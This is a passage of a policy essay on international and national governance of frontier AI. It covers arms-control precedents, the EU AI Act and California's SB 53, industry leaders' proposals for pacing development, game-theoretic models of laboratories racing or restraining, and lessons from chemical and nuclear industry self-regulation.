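The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. States also declared 97 production facilities. The inspectors have had less success with weapons that governments hide. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its weapons, but the treaty's own investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had gone on using chemical weapons. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the treaty's strongest tool, which the AI draft includes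 in weaker form, remained untested.

The nuclear non-proliferation regime combines the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with inspections by the IAEA. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though American security guarantees and the difficulty of making a bomb also held countries back. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991, and its discovery led the IAEA to seek broader powers. North Korea left the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite sanctions.

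Most people would call the nuclear nonproliferation regime a partial success, because the world can survive a ninth nuclear power. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence outside their treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard a similar record would be a disaster, so their regime would have to do much better than the nuclear one that inspired it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful of these treaties, has no international inspectorate. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They have eliminated about 99% of the substances it controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Members report their own production and use, restrict trade with non-members, and pay into a fund that helps poorer countries comply. They can also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty.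 Atmospheric measurements have helped to expose violations. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

A handful of companies made most of the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol and could sell substitutes, so complying was affordable and sometimes profitable. No company has a safe substitute for a more capable AI model, and governments want such models for their own security. But AI shares two features that helped earlier treaties: its key hardware has few producers, and large data centres are hard to hide. Dangerous biology has neither, so the record of earlier treaties supports a mandate with inspections considerably more for frontier AI than for engineered pathogens.

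### Deadlock

The usual objection is that states will never agree to such a mandate, or will agree too late. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a March paper for the British think tank Chatham House, describes binding coordination on many aspects of AI as close to impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or to its training processes, which the MIRI draft would require. Smaller powers fear losing access to the technology, and international institutions lack technical skill and any means of enforcement.

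Arms control has often been slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol much sooner, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could break the deadlock. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks. They also treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning that a crisis does not guarantee a coordinated response. They recommend preparing treaties, technical tools and diplomatic channels in advance, so that governments have sensible options ready when they are frightened enough to act.

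The advice is sound, but its examples support a mandate less than they seem to. Within five months of Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that required them to notify one another of nuclear accidents, but it did not let anyone inspect or close a reactor. The Basel rules have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. In both cases a crisis quickly led to shared standards, but enforcement was left to governments. The AI incidents of 2026, which were far smaller, led to a one-page voluntary accord.

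Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous. Bostrom points out that protection could be needed very soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before. With superintelligence, if the draft is right, humanity might not recover from the first unmistakable disaster.

Attention has grown since the Chatham House paper. Four days after Amodei's first essay, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders made work on international law urgent. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *Statement* but said that the situation urgently required practical solutions.

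The other option is a bargain between the United States and China, whose governments have begun to talk about AI. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, doubts that they will reach one soon, because arms control has succeeded only between equals and Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. The claim about equals fits the treaties between the superpowers, but it is too strong as a general rule, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. If Sacks is right that the American lead is only six to nine months, the two countries are nearly equal now, and by Mahmood's reasoning a bargain would be easier today than after the United States had pulled further ahead.

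Even MIRI does not expect governments to sign its draft straight away. It proposes that the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that each start tracking the chips within its borders. They would then set up secure channels between officials, warn each other of major training runs and develop voluntary commitments. Only after that would they negotiate limits that inspectors can verify.

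## The case for voluntary agreements backed by national law

MIRI's plan starts with voluntary steps and ends with a treaty. Supporters of the mixed view put national law in between, because a government can pass a statute without waiting for rival countries. In the strongest version of this view, companies try out precautions first, since they know the technology and can change course quickly. Legislators then require everyone to adopt the ones that prove workable. Until then, companies keep their promises partly because they expect a harsher law if they don't.

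### How the prospect of law sustains a promise

A research paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that policymakers could encourage AI companies to develop their risk management practices quickly and keep revising them, instead of either imposing detailed rules or waiting for those practices to mature. Once one company has taken a precaution, its rivals also find it harder to tell legislators that the precaution is impossible.

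The rest of the argument relies on companies' fear of a strict law. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a company $1 billion, and that a strict law would cost it $5 billion more than its existing promise does. If nothing else matters to the company, it will keep the promise only if breaking it would raise the chance of such a law by more than 20 percentage points. In an industry with several companies, one breach may not raise the chance that much. The threat also doesn't deter a company that would welcome the law, as Anthropic says it would, so such a company must have other reasons for restraint.

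The chemical industry offers some evidence. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical makers launched a code called Responsible Care, partly to head off regulation. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members had improved their environmental record no faster than other firms, and apparently more slowly. The code had no real penalties at the time. In the same year John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that companies cut toxic emissions more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they took as a sign that new rules were more likely. States differ in many other ways, so this finding is only suggestive, but together the two studies imply that the threat of law has little effect unless it is credible.

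Maxwell and colleagues also described a problem for the mixed view. In their model, companies restrain themselves just enough that no one finds it worthwhile to campaign for a law. If AI companies do the same, their promises could delay the legislation they were supposed to prepare the way for.

### Two laws built on companies' promises

The European Union passed its binding AI Act first, then left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others. Under the Act, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies can demonstrate that they meet these duties by signing and following the code. Those that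 refuse to sign have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance another way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's AI code of practice in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The AI Act allowed the European Commission to impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, so companies knew that abandoning the drafting would not leave them unregulated.

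The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use them against a large company.

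Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before any law required them to. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

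SB 53 makes breaking a published promise unlawful, but it sets almost no minimum for what a company must promise. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation, while the maximum European fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million.

The federal government could block SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override them. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals for federal law, still described safety frameworks as a legal requirement in California and New York.

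### From disclosure to testing

Anthropic had supported SB 53, but nine months after California enacted it, Amodei decided that disclosure was no longer enough. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the danger would take. He thought a detailed law might burden companies with useless tests and miss the real risks, so he favoured transparency, which would produce evidence for a narrower law later.

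By June 2026 he thought the evidence existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He compared AI to aircraft, which kill people if companies build them badly, and proposed regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would have to test models above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only on the basis of those risks and with safeguards against political favouritism.

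This is the mixed view's timetable in practice, and it is sensible for dangers that come with warning, as cyberattacks did. A loss of control over AI might come with too little warning. Amodei partly allows for this by proposing to lay the groundwork now for stricter rules, in case AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

### The employees' letter and the three steps

In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a published plan for regulating AI. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Employees of frontier AI companies then made a more ambitious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July. The 1,171 who have signed it include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia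 Zhao. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed party to check that everyone was slowing down at once. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The letter is good evidence that people inside rival companies see the same collective action problem, but weaker evidence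 that the companies would accept a solution, since the employees signed as individuals.

Amodei's September essay turned the idea of pacing into a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to support some of this, because competition law may stand in the way.
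3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, paying close attention to verification.

A company can take the first step by itself, as Anthropic promised to do. The second step needs some help from governments, and the third needs more. Amodei does not insist on a strict order, but he puts evaluators first because without them nobody could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. He hopes for an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. Congress seldom legislates on a new subject that quickly, so there is a strong practical reason to begin with promises.

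### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei moved from steps to legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
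- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, on the pattern of bank supervisors.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The June proposal would have let the government block only deployment. The new one also covers models a company keeps for itself, which matters because these models can still help build their successors.

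The first three principles fit the mixed view well, since companies already assess risks, pay for outside tests and, in Anthropic's case, admit evaluators. The last two are more speculative. Anthropic has begun its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei would put into law. The gap suggests how much more a company will accept when its rivals must accept it too. Companies have yet to agree on a measure for capability thresholds, as Pachocki's trouble with perplexity shows, but they do seem to want one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each successive threshold.

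Amodei would make federal law a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts the strategy behind them, because copying even the best company's precautions into law will not make anyone safe if those precautions are badly inadequate. This objection limits the mixed view, since companies can show legislators which precautions are feasible, but somebody else has to judge whether those precautions are sufficient.

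### Should an industry leader set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, says he thinks Amodei is probably sincere but is the wrong person to design the rules. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way. He writes that embedded supervisors are effective in banking only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

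Most of this supports the legal half of the mixed view. Compulsory evaluators would answer the complaint that Anthropic could change its mind, but not the complaint about money, because a legally required auditor can still depend on the company that pays it, as Arthur Andersen did. There is unusually good evidence on this point from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in which some plants instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and knew that others might recheck their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. A frontier AI law could copy this by charging the companies a levy and letting a public body choose the evaluators.

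Anthropic proposed something weaker in a draft bill that it showed to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

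Anthropic's leaked draft bill bears on the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. After safety advocates reacted angrily, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The principles Amodei published six weeks after the leak were much stricter. Public pressure may have caused the change, although he may already have been moving that way.

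Sacks calls the November plan regulatory capture for the opposite reason, that its rules would be too heavy for small firms. The plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt. But a newcomer would face the full burden just as it caught up with the leaders, so his objection has some merit. The October draft seems to me better evidence of capture, because it shows what a company asked for when it did not expect the public to read the draft. Legislators can still use what companies know, but they should write the bill themselves.

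Congress may not write such a law soon. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. This is the mixed view's most awkward problem in the United States, since companies have little reason to fear a law that they do not expect to pass. Europe's fallback clause is the best remedy available, but a legislature has to pass such a clause before it can put pressure on companies.

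### Laboratories in other countries

Supporters of international mandates object that a national law binds only one country's laboratories, so it may simply change who builds the most dangerous system first.

Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose American companies produced two major new models a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each, while Chinese companies never waited. If all progress stopped during each wait, the Americans would lose four to six months a year, and their lead would last between one and three years. In practice it would last longer, because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei would also tighten controls on the export of advanced chips to China. National law could therefore allow time to negotiate an agreement with China, but it could not replace one.

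A national or regional law can also bind foreign companies that sell where it applies. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it trained the model, and few large developers want to give up European customers. The Act does not apply to laboratories that sell nothing there or to military programmes.

National law would also give each country inspectors, tests and incident reports that it could later show to other countries. The United States and China have already set up a hotline for AI incidents. A government that cannot measure what its own companies are training has little to offer in negotiations about verification.

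## Can an agreement hold when breaking it pays?

Inspectors can show whether a laboratory has kept an agreement, but the laboratory also needs a reason to keep it. Supporters of voluntary agreements and supporters of mandates make different guesses about how strong that reason can be when nobody has the authority to punish a breach. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the disagreement more precise. The American chemical and nuclear industries have both tried to regulate themselves, with very different results.

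### Two games

Suppose two laboratories must each choose between restraint and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If they play only once, promising restraint doesn't change either laboratory's incentive to race. In an assurance game, each prefers restraint as long as the other restrains too, and races only because it fears being left behind, so a promise can work if the other side believes it.

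The payoffs below, for one of the two laboratories, describe an assurance game. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so the rival must be more than two-thirds likely to show restraint. A laboratory that put the chance at 60% would race even though it wanted restraint, and its rival might be reasoning the same way.

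An agreement among more companies requires more trust in each one. Six companies signed the White House accord. Suppose a restrained company would be hurt as much by one racing rival as by five, and each of the other five were independently 90% likely to show restraint. The chance that all five would show restraint is 59%, which is below the threshold.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a general version of this comparison to identify five things that make cooperation more likely: trust and four changes to the payoffs. In the table, raising the 4 or the 0 by one point, or lowering the 3 or the 2 by one point, would each reduce the required probability from two-thirds to one-half. For example, a fund that compensated a company for restraining alone would raise the 0, and a legal penalty for racing would lower the 3. Askell and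 colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for them.

The halt on mirror bacteria is close to an assurance game. A researcher who considers a gain-of-function experiment safe and wants to publish it first faces something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. So does a DNA manufacturer that could save money and win impatient customers by not screening orders.

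Which game frontier AI companies are playing depends largely on how great they believe the danger is. A company that thinks an unsafe model could kill its own staff along with everybody else may prefer restraint if its rivals restrain too. A company that thinks the danger is small is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that shares Sacks's opinion may see little reason for restraint. Good evidence about risk could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is why Askell and colleagues put correcting false beliefs first among their four strategies. The others are joint research on safety, more openness to oversight, and rewards for meeting safety standards.

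Public statements are weak evidence of which game a company is in, because a company that planned to race would also benefit from persuading its rivals to slow down.

### Repeated play and verification

Laboratories deal with each other for years, so if one breaks the agreement, the others can punish it later by racing too. The threat of this punishment can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

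Suppose two laboratories play the game every quarter. Each receives R when both restrain and P when both race. A laboratory that races while the other restrains receives T. Each restrains until it catches the other racing, after which both race forever. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value a laboratory puts on a payoff next quarter relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if the laboratory is impatient or doubts that the game will continue.

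If the rival takes k quarters to detect a breach, the cheat receives T for k quarters and P from then on. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + Pδᵏ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must therefore be at least 0.5 if the rival detects a breach after one quarter, and at least 0.84 if detection takes four. For a laboratory with a δ of 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15 in total. Cheating is worth only 9 if the rival detects it after one quarter, so the laboratory would keep its promise. If detection takes four quarters, cheating is worth 16.8 and the laboratory would break its promise.

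Embedded evaluators or chip tracking could strengthen an agreement just by shortening the delay before other parties detect a violation. This is the main theoretical case for verification, and it applies with or without a central enforcer.

Verification also has to avoid false alarms. If there were a 5% chance each quarter that one laboratory wrongly accused the other, and any accusation started a permanent race, the agreement would have a 36% chance of lasting five years. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can prevent such a collapse, but they acknowledge that their model assumes each company understands exactly what the other has done. A promise to "develop responsibly" is too vague to meet that assumption, while a promise not to start a training run above a stated size comes much closer.

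The condition fails if a laboratory can cheat to win a prize that ends the game. In the example, a laboratory with a δ of 0.8 values continued restraint at 15. If it could win a prize worth 20 and leave its rivals unable to respond, the threat of a later race would not deter it. The problem can also spread to earlier rounds, because laboratories that expect everyone to race in the final round have less reason to restrain themselves in the round before, and so on.

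Some people expect the first superintelligent AI to be such a prize. Askell and colleagues consider the idea of a definite finish line speculative and think AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

If a single breach could give a laboratory a decisive lead, inspectors must catch it before it succeeds, because punishment afterwards comes too late. The IAEA plans its inspections on this principle, aiming to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month because a state might need only weeks to turn it into parts for a bomb. Suppose a decisive AI training run took six months and evaluators noticed it after one. Rivals that had been level with the cheating laboratory could resume their own work only a month behind, so it would have gained little. If evaluators took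 five months to notice, the cheating laboratory would probably win. Nobody knows how long a decisive run would take, so the necessary speed of verification is also unknown.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends with a winner, in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

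A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster for n teams with enmity e is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ = 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the gap between the lowest and highest possible capability. In that case, two teams at full enmity run a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

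Those percentages follow from simple assumptions and are not forecasts, so the direction of each effect is more useful than its size. In the model, lower enmity always makes the race safer, which supports agreements to share benefits or merge projects. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI first. Fewer teams usually make the race safer as well, contrary to the idea in *Gaming the Future* that many independent judges protect everyone. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams sometimes reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

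Surprisingly, giving teams more information can raise the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if each learns the other's. Teams that know they are weak cut their precautions, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind.

This is a weaker argument against verification than it first seems, because the harmful information in the model is about capability, and the model includes no way for teams to make promises about safety or check them. An inspector could report that a company had kept its promise without revealing how close it was to its next AI model. This would be harder under Pachocki's proposal, because its limits depend on a measure of capability. Companies could reduce the problem by having outsiders publish only whether each AI model was below the limit.

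### Lessons from shared pastures

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* lists government regulation, private markets and community self-organising as the three main solutions to collective action problems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom did much of the classic work on self-organising. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined groups that had managed shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money.

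Ostrom found eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Laboratories meet some of them much better than others:

1. *Clear boundaries.* Members know who may use the resource and what it includes. Frontier AI companies are few and easy to name, but nobody has a complete list of the laboratories that could make a dangerous pathogen.
2. *Rules that fit local conditions.* Burdens should also be in proportion to benefits. A halt on mirror bacteria that allows work on mirror proteins fits the science better than a ban on everything mirror-image. A single computing limit may burden a small AI company more than a large one.
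3. *A say for those who must follow the rules.* Biologists at Asilomar had this, and AI companies would have it in any agreement they wrote. The public, who would suffer from an accident, might not.
4. *Monitoring by members or people answerable to them.* A farmer can see when a neighbour takes too much water. An AI company cannot see inside a rival's data centre, and a biologist rarely sees inside a rival's freezer.
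5. *Penalties that start small and grow.* The White House accord has none. Companies could begin by publishing a violation and then exclude a repeat offender from shared safety research.
6. *Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes.* AI companies have no agreed referee to decide, for instance, whether two models' perplexity scores are comparable. Biologists can take some disputes to their institutions and funders.
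7. *Freedom to organise.* Governments must at least tolerate the group's rules. Scientists generally have this freedom, but competition law may limit it for companies.
8. *Layers of organisation.* Large systems need small groups inside bigger ones. Biology has safety committees in institutions, national funders and international societies. AI has little between a company's own policy and an agreement among all the leaders.

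Frontier AI companies do best on boundaries and worst on monitoring, penalties and resolving disputes. These weaknesses matter most when a member stands to gain by cheating.

Ostrom's cases are often cited, correctly, as evidence that people can manage without a central authority. But villagers who fine their neighbours have more power than laboratories that only exchange promises. Villagers can also recover from mistakes. One extra cow does little lasting damage to a pasture, and the village can adjust its rules the next summer, whereas an agreement about engineered pathogens might have to work the first time.

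### The chemical industry's code

The American chemical makers' trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, when polls showed that the public judged the industry as a whole. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the decade. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

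King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other firms using official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated each plant's likely pollution from its size and line of business, so they could tell whether a firm polluted more than expected and how fast it improved.

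Firms were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known. After the programme began, the yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad firms look alike and reduced the pressure on the bad ones.

Firms chose whether to join rather than being randomly assigned. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the members' disadvantage relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant. The apparent harm is therefore doubtful, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

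Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by roughly two-thirds. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. On these figures, the code worked where firms had a selfish reason to follow it. If AI companies are similar, voluntary agreements will do more to prevent theft of their models than to prevent harm that falls mostly on outsiders.

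The trade association eventually replaced the codes and began a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks.

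### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* and judged INPO a striking success. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at one plant could ruin all the utilities.

INPO inspects plants, grades them, and presents the results to the utility's chief executive. By about 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO's president, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010.

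That large improvement does not show how much INPO contributed, because every nuclear utility joined and there are no non-members for comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement. Utilities also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania offers better evidence of how INPO and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), worked together. The history comes from a letter by INPO's president, which the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and warned the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant their lowest grade. Managers were defensive, and the problems continued. On 31 March 1987, 27 months after the first warning, the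 NRC ordered the plant to shut down following reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

INPO had correctly identified a bad plant but failed to make its managers fix it. Its criticism carried more weight once the regulator had acted. In September 1987 INPO again gave the plant its lowest grade, and Austin resigned in February 1988 after INPO's damning report became public (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). The NRC also imposed its largest fine on a utility to that date (NRC, 1988).

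The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that it had done so twice, leading to one shutdown. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, had no outside inspectors and no comparable threat. Nuclear utilities were also fewer than chemical companies, and regulation limited competition among them, so a cautious utility did not lose customers to a careless one.

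The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was not always a strong regulator. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had still not made, some of which the NRC had treated as resolved since 1978. Peer pressure therefore probably achieved something by itself, and an imperfect regulator may be enough to make it effective.

Insurance added more pressure. The commentator Devanney argues that American law makes nuclear plants share the cost of one another's accidents, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Insurance can thus punish a cheat without a central enforcer. In a summary of his book *The Darwinian Trap*, Ronn proposes a similar system for AI, in which markets would score companies on the harm they were likely to do, and suppliers that dealt with a low-scoring company would damage their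 own scores. A chipmaker might then refuse to supply a reckless AI company. The proposal takes advantage of the small number of companies that make advanced chips, but nobody has shown that suppliers would give up a profitable customer over a forecast. Nuclear insurers have a much stronger motive, because they may have to pay for an accident.

Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI companies are few and fear that one company's disaster would hurt them all. But they compete directly for customers, as chemical firms do, and they lack an American regulator with anything like the NRC's powers. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably do worse than the original unless a government backed it. It should also be separate from the industry's lobbyists. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill doubted that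 the oil industry's main lobbying group could set reliable safety standards. The commission wanted a body like INPO to supplement government oversight, not replace it.

### What would settle the question

In game theory, a voluntary agreement can hold even when members would gain by breaking it, provided they value the future, detect cheating quickly and can still respond when they find it. INPO does not show that companies can do without the law. The most useful test would be a costly promise among direct competitors, with good verification and no realistic threat of legislation, but neither industry provides one.

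Frontier AI companies could run a small version of that test by agreeing to delay their next models by 60 days and letting outsiders check that they comply. If every company waited, including one that could have taken the lead, supporters of the voluntary view would have much better evidence than they have now. If the companies waited only once Congress was close to passing a law, the result would favour the mixed view. If a company secretly trained a model despite good checks, that would strengthen the case for compulsion.

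A company could also measure the detection time directly. With its board's permission, a small team could hide a harmless training run, and the company could record how long the evaluators took to find it. If the evaluators needed a year, promises about training would deserve little trust.

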